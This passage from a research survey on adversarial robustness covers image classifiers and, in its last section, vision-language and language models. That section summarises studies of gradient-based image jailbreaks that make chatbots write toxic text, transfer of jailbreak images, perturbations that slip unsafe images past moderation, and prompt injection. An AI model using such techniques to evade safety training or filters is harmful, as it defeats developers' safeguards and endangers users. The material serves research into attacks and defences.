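Studies disagreed for some time about whether adversarial training helps on corrupted images. Ford and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that L_infinity training could strongly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C, especially to fog and low contrast. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) pointed out that earlier studies had used publicly available robust networks without adjusting the perturbation budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10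 at several budgets. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the standard budget of 8/255.

The budget that protects best against attacks is therefore not the best one for corruptions. Kireev and colleagues explain that a larger budget lowers standard accuracy, which eventually lowers accuracy on corrupted images as well. Training with a small budget also takes only twice the computation of standard training, because a one-step attack is enough.

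On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, the gains almost disappeared. The table also includes the data augmentation method AugMix, used with an extra loss that rewards consistent predictions on altered copies of an image. RLAT is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the values inside the network as well as the pixels.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
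|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| L_infinity adversarial, best budget | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| L_2 adversarial, best budget | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

On both datasets, AugMix helped far more than adversarial training in either norm. Combining AugMix with RLAT added another one or two points. Kireev and colleagues chose each budget using the same corruptions they tested on, which could inflate the results, but they report that using separate corruptions to choose it made no difference.

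Adversarial training with an L_2 budget of only 0.1 improves accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which is surprising because the corruptions change the images by about ten times that amount. When every training image instead had random noise of a realistic size (a standard deviation of 0.05), accuracy on corrupted images was 80.5%, lower than with L_2 adversarial training. The network had overfit to that noise level, and its loss was lowest just below 0.05 and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to only half of the images in each batch avoided this overfitting and raised accuracy to 85.0%, though the comparison favors this method because the test corruptions include noise.

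### AdvProp

AdvProp uses adversarial images to raise accuracy, not to resist attacks. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that attacked images have different statistics from clean ones. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. If a batch mixes clean and attacked images, the mean and variance describe neither group well.

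AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalisation layers. In each training step,

1. PGD attacks the clean images, using the second set of layers.
2. The network processes the clean images with the first set and the attacked images with the second.
3. Training lowers the sum of the two losses, and all other layers learn from both groups.

AdvProp uses a second set of batch-normalization layers for attacked images and discards it after training. On ResNet-50, conventional training on a mixture of clean and attacked images lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. The benefits were larger for EfficientNet-B7, a bigger and more accurate network.

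| EfficientNet-B7 training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error (mCE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 84.5% | 37.7% | 59.4 |
| mixture of clean and attacked images | 85.1% | 40.4% | 56.0 |
| AdvProp | 85.2% | 44.7% | 52.9 |

The mixture alone helped this network, so the separate layers account for only about half of the gain on ImageNet-C. Xie and colleagues suggest that earlier work had always found a loss because it used weaker networks and a budget of 16 brightness levels, where they used 4. Smaller EfficientNets did best with a budget of 1. Adversarial images were most useful when they stayed close to the originals, as in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues.

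Most of the 7-point gain on ImageNet-A may simply reflect the 0.7-point gain on ImageNet. Models usually gain at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each point on ImageNet, which would predict about 5.6 of the 7 points. This calculation is approximate because Taori and colleagues measured that rate on only the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. The fall in ImageNet-C error is harder to explain this way. AdvProp also takes a lot of computation, because every training step includes an attack. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 passes through the data to save computation severely reduced its accuracy.

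### Why noise and fog give opposite results

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the picture, like the gradual change from sky to ground, and high-frequency patterns carry fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured which frequencies each corruption changes by subtracting clean images from their corrupted copies. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Noise alters all frequencies about equally, and many kinds of blur remove fine detail, so both affect high frequencies much more than fog does.

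They proposed that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. If so, adversarial training should improve accuracy on noisy and blurred images and reduce it on foggy ones. To check this without attacks, they also trained a network with a filter that removed high frequencies from its input. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10-C.

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained behind the filter |
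|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

The adversarially trained network and the filtered one improved on the same corruptions and got worse on the same others, which supports the explanation. In another test, Yin and colleagues added noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did far better.

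Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the score. It raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error, with the ordinary network set to 100, worsened to 108. Mean corruption error averages the ratios of the two networks' error rates, so the rise in fog errors from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7, outweighs the large improvement on glass blur, a ratio of 0.46. For someone who expects mostly noisy or blurred pictures, the results for those corruptions are more useful than either average.

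The explanation is incomplete for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, expecting it to cope better with fog. At the highest severity, its accuracy on foggy images was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% after ordinary training. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the content of a photograph. They also tested adversarial training only on CIFAR-10. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that a network's sensitivity to different frequencies depends on its architecture and dataset as well as its training, so the pattern may differ for a large ImageNet transformer.

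The same idea may explain why results differ across natural shifts. Small perturbations mostly disrupt faint, detailed patterns, so adversarial training teaches a network to rely on coarser ones. This helps when the new images lack realistic texture, as in ImageNet-R. ImageNetV2's photographs still contain the fine detail that ordinary networks use, so relying on it less lowers accuracy. On ObjectNet, some of the coarse patterns that survive an attack, such as the background, are misleading. Moayeri and colleagues' constant ratio on ImageNet-C could likewise be an average of gains on noise and losses in fog. No single experiment has tested this explanation on all of these datasets.

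### Does robust accuracy survive a shift?

Attackers can start from photographs outside a standard test set. A defender therefore needs to know how well a network resists attacks on new photographs, not just how accurately it classifies them unaltered.

Croce and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks collected in RobustBench on corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C), newly collected images (CIFAR-10.1), and CINIC-10, whose images come partly from another source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher standard accuracy on all three datasets. However, these networks often had higher standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 too, which could explain the result without any effective robustness.

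Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the shifted images and found a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on those images and on the original ones. Someone choosing between two robust networks can therefore expect the one that does better on the standard test to do better on similar new images too. But the correlation doesn't measure how much robust accuracy the networks lose, and it would be perfect even if every network lost half.

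Robust accuracy will almost certainly be lower on newly collected images, because it can never exceed clean accuracy on the same images. The Swin-L network of Liu and colleagues has 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet. If it followed the ordinary trend on ImageNetV2, its clean accuracy there would be about 68%. If 78% of those correct answers stayed correct under attack, as on ImageNet, its robust accuracy would be about 53%. It could be lower if attacks succeed more often on unfamiliar photographs. Croce and colleagues tested only ResNets and WideResNets, so the correlation they found may not hold for newer designs like Swin-L.

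New images may also belong to none of the classes the network was trained on. The network should then give its answer with low confidence, so that the user can set the image aside. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on L_infinity attacks were worse than ordinary networks at this. Their confidence scores did not separate unfamiliar images, such as house numbers and textures, from familiar ones as well. Networks trained on L_2 attacks did about as well as ordinary ones.

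### Is robustness to attack only a matter of security?

One reply to the poor results on natural shifts is that they were to be expected, because a defense against deliberate attacks does not have to protect against natural shifts as well. Taori and colleagues accept much of this. They call adversarial examples "a genuine security problem" regardless of how they relate to natural shifts, and did not want their findings to discourage research on attacks.

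The reply works for papers that claim only to stop an attacker, but many claim more. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) treats defence against attacks as a security issue, but it also describes robust networks as more reliable in general and reviews applications beyond security. Evidence from ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet counts against a general claim of reliability, even if it doesn't affect the security claim.

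Users also have to weigh security against the loss of clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L lost 6.2 points of clean accuracy and reached 60.1% robust accuracy. By Goodfellow's formula, that trade is worthwhile only if more than about 9% of inputs come from attackers who stay within the bound. An upload filter might receive that large a share, but a photo album probably would not.

A defender also cannot always separate security from natural errors. In the test set attack of Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker uses only unmodified pictures, so each additional new photograph that a model misclassifies is another one the attacker can use.

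## Do robust models learn better or more human-like features?

Adversarially trained networks often transfer better to new tasks than ordinary ones, although the advantage is small when the user retrains every layer. Their gradients show recognisable parts of objects, and image changes designed with these networks can alter what people report seeing. But on images made to expose disagreements, robust networks agree with a person's judgement much less often than another person does.

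### Reusing a network for a new task

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one task, usually ImageNet classification, to another, such as identifying aircraft models. Fixed-feature transfer leaves the existing layers unchanged and trains only a new final layer. Full-network transfer continues training every layer on the new images, which requires more computation. Ordinary networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better with both methods. Since robust networks usually have lower ImageNet accuracy, they would be expected to do worse.

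In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust models usually transfer better than ordinary ones. They trained ResNets of four sizes with L_2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, then adapted them to 12 datasets. The table compares the best ordinary network with the best robust one.

| New dataset | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Full network, ordinary | Full network, robust |
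|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With fixed features, robust networks gained about five points on average, but more than half of that gain came from the two CIFAR datasets. With full-network transfer, the average gain was under one point. The comparison slightly favours the robust networks, because the researchers could choose among several budgets for each dataset. They chose the budget and measured the accuracy on separate training runs, which limits the role of luck.

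The best budget varied widely across datasets. CIFAR-10 did best with a budget of 3, which lowers a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 62.8%. CIFAR-100 did best with 1, and most of the other datasets did best with about 0.1, which lowers ImageNet accuracy only to 74.8%.

Salman and colleagues suspect that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. If two classes differ in only one pixel, by an amount d, a network trained to ignore all changes of L_2 length up to ε cannot use that pixel when d is smaller than ε. Enlarging a 32 by 32 CIFAR image to 224 by 224 turns each pixel into a block of about 7 by 7, which makes the difference between two images about seven times as long in L_2. A budget of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to about 0.43 on the original. To test this, the researchers shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 and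 enlarged them again. The effect of the budget then looked much the same for every dataset as for CIFAR.

ImageNet accuracy still matters for transfer among equally robust networks. Across six other architectures trained with a budget of 3, it closely predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy after full-network transfer (R² = 0.97). Adversarial training thus seems to improve features but also to harm them by lowering accuracy, and small budgets often give the best balance.

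In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 14,400 networks on six datasets to study how the benefit depends on the amount of new data. They started from one ordinary and three robust ResNet-50s. The robust networks' advantage was largest when the new task had few training images. It was also large for house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. Training with an L_2 budget of 3 gave better results than L_infinity training at 4/255 or 8/255.

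Salman and colleagues found that CIFAR needed larger budgets than their other datasets, while Utrera and colleagues found that it needed smaller ones. The difference may come from their comparison datasets. The house numbers and Japanese characters are also small images, but they resemble ImageNet less than CIFAR does. A user would therefore have to consider both how detailed the new images are and how closely they resemble ImageNet, or try several budgets.

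### Fine-tuning and larger pretrained networks

Adapting a robust network can make it less robust. Utrera and colleagues cite work by Shafahi and others in which fine-tuning more layers of a robust network removed more of its robustness.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked how robustness changes during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an ordinary vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, in seven ways on five datasets and repeatedly attacked it along the way with PGD at an L_infinity budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. The researchers suggest that the network first adapts the general features it already has and later learns non-robust features of the new dataset.

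The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depended on which parameters changed. Retraining everything or only the final layer generally gave a poor trade-off. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best method changed only the network's bias terms, the constants added within each layer. On Caltech-256 and two datasets of similar-looking classes, one of birds and one of dogs, the best method added small trainable modules around the attention layers. All of these networks started with ordinary training, so the study does not show how much robustness an adversarially trained network would keep.

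A user seeking clean accuracy would probably gain more from a larger pretrained network than from adversarial training on ImageNet alone. Salman and colleagues' best robust network reached 87.9% on Caltech-256, 1.4 points more than their best ordinary one. Li and colleagues' ordinary transformer, trained on over ten times as many images, reached about 90%, though the two studies used different architectures and test procedures. Adversarial pretraining also takes several times as much computation as ordinary pretraining. It could still help when the user has few labelled images or cannot retrain the whole network. Neither 2020 study tested adversarial pretraining on a much larger dataset, so it is unknown whether its benefit would add to that of more data.

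### Why robust gradients look like objects

The gradient ∇J(x, y) of an ordinary network looks like noise when displayed as an image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradient of an adversarially trained network shows features that people find relevant, such as the edges of the object. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

The straight-line approximation used for FGSM suggests a reason. For an L_2 budget of ε, the worst loss near an image is roughly

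J(x, y) + ε · ‖∇J(x, y)‖₂

Adversarial training lowers this sum, so it discourages large gradients. A network can reduce the second term by ignoring patterns that a change of length ε could reverse. The patterns it still relies on must be strong compared with ε, and outlines and large patches of colour often are. Changing the image in the direction of the gradient then strengthens or weakens something a person can see. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly explain that the training makes the network ignore small changes that people presumably ignore too.

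*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) adds that not all robustness has this effect. Photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. If a network's output changes little when an image moves away from that part, but does change when one realistic image turns into another, its gradients should follow realistic changes. The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing networks' gradients with estimates of the direction in which an image would become more probable. The two became more similar as robustness increased up to an intermediate level, and less similar beyond it, as networks also became insensitive to features that distinguish real objects.

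These gradients make a classifier usable as a crude image generator. One starts from any picture and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class, which is a targeted attack with a large budget. Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that the result resembles the chosen class when the network is robust, whereas an ordinary network usually produces a grainy copy of the starting picture. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports the same effect with randomised smoothing, so it does not depend on one defence.

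In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found that the link also works in the other direction, since training classifiers to have aligned gradients made them significantly more robust to attacks. But aligned gradients describe only how a network responds to changes in its input. They do not show that it would give an unfamiliar image the same label a person would.

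### From texture to shape

Ordinary ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects by texture, while people rely more on shape. Researchers can test this with Stylized ImageNet, which redraws photographs in the style of paintings, keeping the shapes but replacing the original textures. Utrera and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 20.1% of these images correctly without further training, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary one. After fine-tuning on stylised images, the robust network reached 64.2% and the ordinary one 36.1%. The robust network also did better on Caltech-101 images after the researchers lowered their resolution or filtered out fine detail.

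These results fit the evidence that adversarial training shifts a network towards low frequencies. They show that the trained networks depend less on fine texture, but with a score of 20.1%, the networks are still far from reliably recognising objects by shape.

Training for shape does not have the same effect as training against attacks. Utrera and colleagues attacked ResNet-50s with three PGD steps at a small budget of 3/16. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet kept 34.7% accuracy, one trained only on stylised images 25.5%, and one trained on both 38.5%. Salman and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks transferred better to new tasks than networks trained on stylised images. A preference for shape is therefore unlikely to be the only reason robust features are useful.

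### Changing what people report

If robust networks use some of the same features as people, changes that fool these networks should affect people too. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed 119 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine groups of animals. Perturbations made with robust networks at an L_2 budget of 30 changed about 90% of answers.

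Damage to the picture could explain some of those changes, since any answer other than the original animal counted as a change. A targeted version of the experiment, which used a robust ResNet-50 to push each picture towards a chosen animal, is more informative. People reported the chosen animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size had no such effect when they were made with an ordinary network or by blending in a random photograph of the chosen animal. The robust network was therefore unusually efficient at making one animal look like another.

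The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and on random noise (70%). Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference in the untargeted test, so the effect does not seem to depend on short viewing times.

The perturbations were small compared with the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs (about 130), but several times larger than the usual budget of 4/255 allows. The experiment shows that people and robust networks share some features, but it does not suggest that the faint perturbations that fool ordinary networks also fool people.

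The match was also incomplete, since people needed about twice as large a change as a separately trained robust network did for the same drop in accuracy. Networks trained at an L_2 budget of 3 had the strongest effect on people, and those trained at 1 or 10 had a weaker one. Gaziv and colleagues also found that L_infinity-trained networks were significantly worse than L_2-trained ones at steering people's answers.

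### Images on which robust networks disagree

An experiment that starts from a network's own features can miss features the network lacks. Reznik and colleagues therefore looked for images that two robust networks label differently, since at least one label must differ from a person's. They used four ImageNet networks (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L), all trained on L_infinity attacks at 4/255.

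For networks f and g and two classes A and B, they searched for an image x that minimises

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to class A. The sum is close to zero only if f is confident that the image shows, say, a lion and g is confident that it shows a race car. Searching over raw pixels had produced unrecognisable pictures in earlier work, so the researchers searched over the inputs of an image generator instead. Their search used no gradients, which ruled out gradient masking as a problem.

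They made 1,008 images, three for every combination of network pair and ordered class pair. Sixty people each saw 168 images and chose between the two classes for each one. Each network agreed with people at a rate close to chance on the images made to challenge it, from 48.6% for ViT-B to 51.3% for ResNet-101. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the image 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten viewers agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3 to 54.5% of the time.

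The way the researchers selected the images partly explains this result. If a person chooses "lion", the network that answered "lion" agrees and the other does not. The two networks' agreement rates on their shared images therefore add up to 100%, so the four networks must average about 50%, however closely they resemble people as a group.

A single network could still have scored much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's outputs, with realistic variation, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9%. The result with real people therefore shows that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others, and that the search could find errors in all four that people did not make. It cannot show how common such errors are on ordinary photographs.

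To see whether the disagreement extended beyond the attacked networks, the researchers tested 17 other robust networks on the same images. These networks were not used to make the images, so their average agreement with people was not forced to be 50%. Agreement with individual people averaged 67.3% and ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks were therefore a little over halfway from chance to human agreement. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree noticeably more with people, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

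This is better evidence of a general gap, but the comparison still favours people. The images were designed to fool robust ImageNet networks, and some of the errors probably carried over to the other 17, which were trained similarly. Nobody searched for images on which two people disagree, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that such a search might reveal weaknesses in individual people.

The study also included no ordinary networks, so it does not show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues suggests that it can. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified small images differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. The different training norms may also explain some of the contrast with Gaziv and colleagues, who got their best results with L_2 training. Robust networks can share some features with people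 and still have different class boundaries, because adversarial training constrains their outputs only near the training photographs.

### Do robust networks converge?

In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks learn nearly the same representations (the values that a layer computes for an image), whatever their architecture or random starting parameters. If so, researchers could study one robust network and apply what they learned to the rest.

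Much of the evidence came from linear CKA, a measure of similarity between representations:

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / ( ‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖ )

R and R′ are tables of the values that two networks compute, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Each column is shifted so that it averages zero. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two tables differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

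In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) re-examined the proposal that robust networks have representations more similar to one another. They used L_2 budgets of up to 3 and added three measures of similarity. On ImageNet, robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the measures rose significantly with robustness when the networks processed ordinary images.

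Klabunde and colleagues found that pairs of robust networks gave the same answer on unaltered ImageNet photographs less often than pairs of ordinary networks did. Lower accuracy probably explains some of this, because two networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones. But agreement was much lower than the differences in accuracy alone would require.

They traced much of the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. When they replaced that layer in each robust network with a newly trained one, most pairs agreed more often than before, and more often than ordinary networks did, even though the new versions were less accurate and somewhat less robust. Robust ImageNet networks may therefore extract similar information from a photograph but use it differently to assign a label.

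## What has carried over to vision-language and language models?

Small perturbations still fool models that take images as input, and adversarial training still gives some protection. But the norm ball has no good equivalent for text. An attacker can usually write anything to a chatbot, and researchers often disagree about which replies count as failures.

### Perturbed images

A vision-language model writes text in response to pictures and words. In a typical open model, a vision encoder such as CLIP's turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. Gradients pass through every part, so anyone who has the parameters can compute how each pixel affects the reply.

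Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used such gradients to test alignment, the training meant to make a chatbot helpful and harmless. They ran PGD on the open models LLaVA, Mini GPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter to find images that would make the models write toxic phrases. The attack succeeded every time, with an average L_2 change of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. On a 224 by 224 image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.86 is equivalent to changing each value by about half a brightness level.

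Carlini and colleagues let their attack change the input by any amount, started from random noise, and measured the size of the change afterwards. They saw no inherent reason for this attacker to keep the change small, and reported its size only to show how easy the attack was. They also counted any reply containing the chosen phrase as toxic, but the presence of that phrase is weak evidence that the reply could help someone do harm.

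Attacks that changed only text did much worse. The better of two methods succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an aligned chatbot. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases for an older model, GPT-2. In each case, a brute-force search had already found a working input. The better method solved only 11% of them, so its low success rate against Vicuna was poor evidence of robustness.

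### Jailbreak images seldom transfer

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer has trained it to withhold. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied over 40 open models. With full access to a model, they always found an image that jailbroke it, and the same image worked for many different requests. But images made for one model had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Images made for eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no models outside the group.

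Adversarial examples for classifiers often transfer between architectures, but for vision-language models, Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-copies. An adversarial image raised the score for harmful, useful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on three models that differed from the attacked one only in having extra training data. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%. Images made for eight close relatives of a target did transfer well to it. The researchers noted that a different attack might have transferred more broadly.

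They suggested that an image may offer an attack too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ options, while a 512 by 512 colour image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With so many options, a search can find an image that works only on the attacked models. This cannot be the whole explanation, because ImageNet pictures also have an enormous number of possible perturbations, yet attacks on classifiers still transfer.

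Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed that attacks transfer when they change an input that models share, but not when they change a model's internal representation. Suppose one model computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x. A second model uses a rotated representation and rotates its weights to match, so that it gives the same output for every x. Any change to x then affects both models equally. If an attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the outputs change by

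w · δ in the first model, and w · Qδ in the second

where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions and the best L_2 attack on the first model, the second effect is typically only about 1/√H of the first. With H = 4,096, that is less than 2%.

Experiments on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design were consistent with this account: perturbations of the pixels transferred, while perturbations of inner layers mostly did not. Gupta and colleagues regard an image given to a vision-language model as more like a perturbation of an inner layer, because the encoder's output goes straight into the language model. They found that jailbreak images could transfer between two models that represented images similarly where the encoder's output enters the language model.

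The proof alone does not explain why the images failed to transfer. An image is also an input to the whole system, and two models that responded identically to every image would fail on the same ones. The explanation therefore also requires that the models respond differently to unusual images. The results of Schaeffer and colleagues support this, because images failed to transfer even between models that began with identical parts but had their connecting networks trained in a different sequence.

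### Images that commercial models misread

Attacks that change how a model interprets a picture transfer much better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only open CLIP models to make images with L_infinity-bounded perturbations. They counted an attack as successful when a commercial model's reply matched a different picture chosen by the attacker. The table compares their attack with an earlier one that used the same CLIP models.

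| Model | Earlier attack | Attack of Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 77.1% |

The earlier attack comes from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The newer models may be harder to attack, but the two papers may also have used different images and criteria for success. Either way, the old attack's low success rate was a poor guide to how well a newer attack would do.

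*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, the models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Because these are selected examples, they show that users can encounter such errors but not how often they do.

These results are compatible with those of Schaeffer and colleagues because the attackers had different goals. Making a model mistake a panda for a dog resembles an attack on a classifier, and encoders trained on similar images may share the features that such an attack exploits. Nie and colleagues found similar representations in the later layers of CLIP and two open vision-language models, which fits the account of Gupta and colleagues. A jailbreak image also has to control what the language model writes. Misreading an image can still be a security problem, as Nie and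 colleagues showed by getting unsafe images past content moderation.

### Adversarial training for vision encoders

Researchers have adversarially trained vision encoders with the same budgets they used for classifiers. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with its usual encoder failed almost completely at a budget of 8/255, while versions with adversarially fine-tuned encoders could still caption pictures and answer questions about them to some extent.

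Others have trained on far more data. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes adversarial training of a CLIP model on DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of captioned images, followed by adversarial fine-tuning within LLaVA. To save compute, the training began with small images and two PGD steps and ended with larger images and four steps.

Scale has also made ordinary image classifiers more robust. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) cite a classifier from the AdvXL project with about a billion parameters that was trained on about five billion examples. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They say adversarial training at this scale raised robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points over earlier work. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language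 Models* (2026) describes using AdvXL networks as encoders for LLaVA, so robust classifiers can be used directly in larger systems.

### Why text has no small norm

An attacker can change a pixel by a single brightness level, so a researcher can shrink the budget until no permitted change affects what a person sees. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because a language model receives tokens from a fixed list and the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes one. Adding "not" to "the bridge is safe" reverses its meaning, while rewriting it as "the crossing will hold" replaces most of the words but keeps much of the meaning. Like a pixel norm, the number of edits therefore doesn't reliably measure how much the meaning changes. Shrinking the budget doesn't fix this for text, because even a single edit can reverse the meaning.

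A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one can define a norm ball around it. But almost every point in the ball corresponds to no token, so nobody could type it. Zaremba and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models through such points, with and without a norm limit. They called this threat model unrealistic because ordinary users cannot submit embeddings, but used it to study a very powerful attacker.

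A jailbreaker also usually has no original text to stay close to. An attack on a classifier has to keep the image similar to the original so that the label stays correct, whereas a jailbreaker needs only an input that produces a harmful reply, whatever that input looks like. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must perturb a given input from those who can submit any input, and jailbreakers are usually the second kind.

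Some attackers do start from an existing text. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read for someone else. The attacker may want the page to look normal but can add whole sentences, so a limit of a few changed words would not describe the threat.

### Are the newer problems harder?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the norm-bounded problem, which is also unsolved.

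The first difficulty is defining success. A classifier's wrong label is easy to recognise, but people disagree about whether a language model's reply is harmful, and non-experts may not know whether bomb-making instructions would work. It is also unclear which attacks to allow. Some studies let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for a classifier because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers.

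Searching for attacks is harder too. PGD can follow the gradient of the loss, but "harmful" has no exact loss function and text does not change smoothly. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts therefore still found worse failures than automatic searches did. Without a bounded set of attacks, defenders also have no clear basis for certifying a model, or adversarially training it, against every permitted attack. Adaptive testing has again overturned claims for several defences.

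Evaluation also introduces errors. Researchers often ask another language model to judge replies, and it may count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters replies with a similar judge can score well because both miss the same harmful replies. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test.

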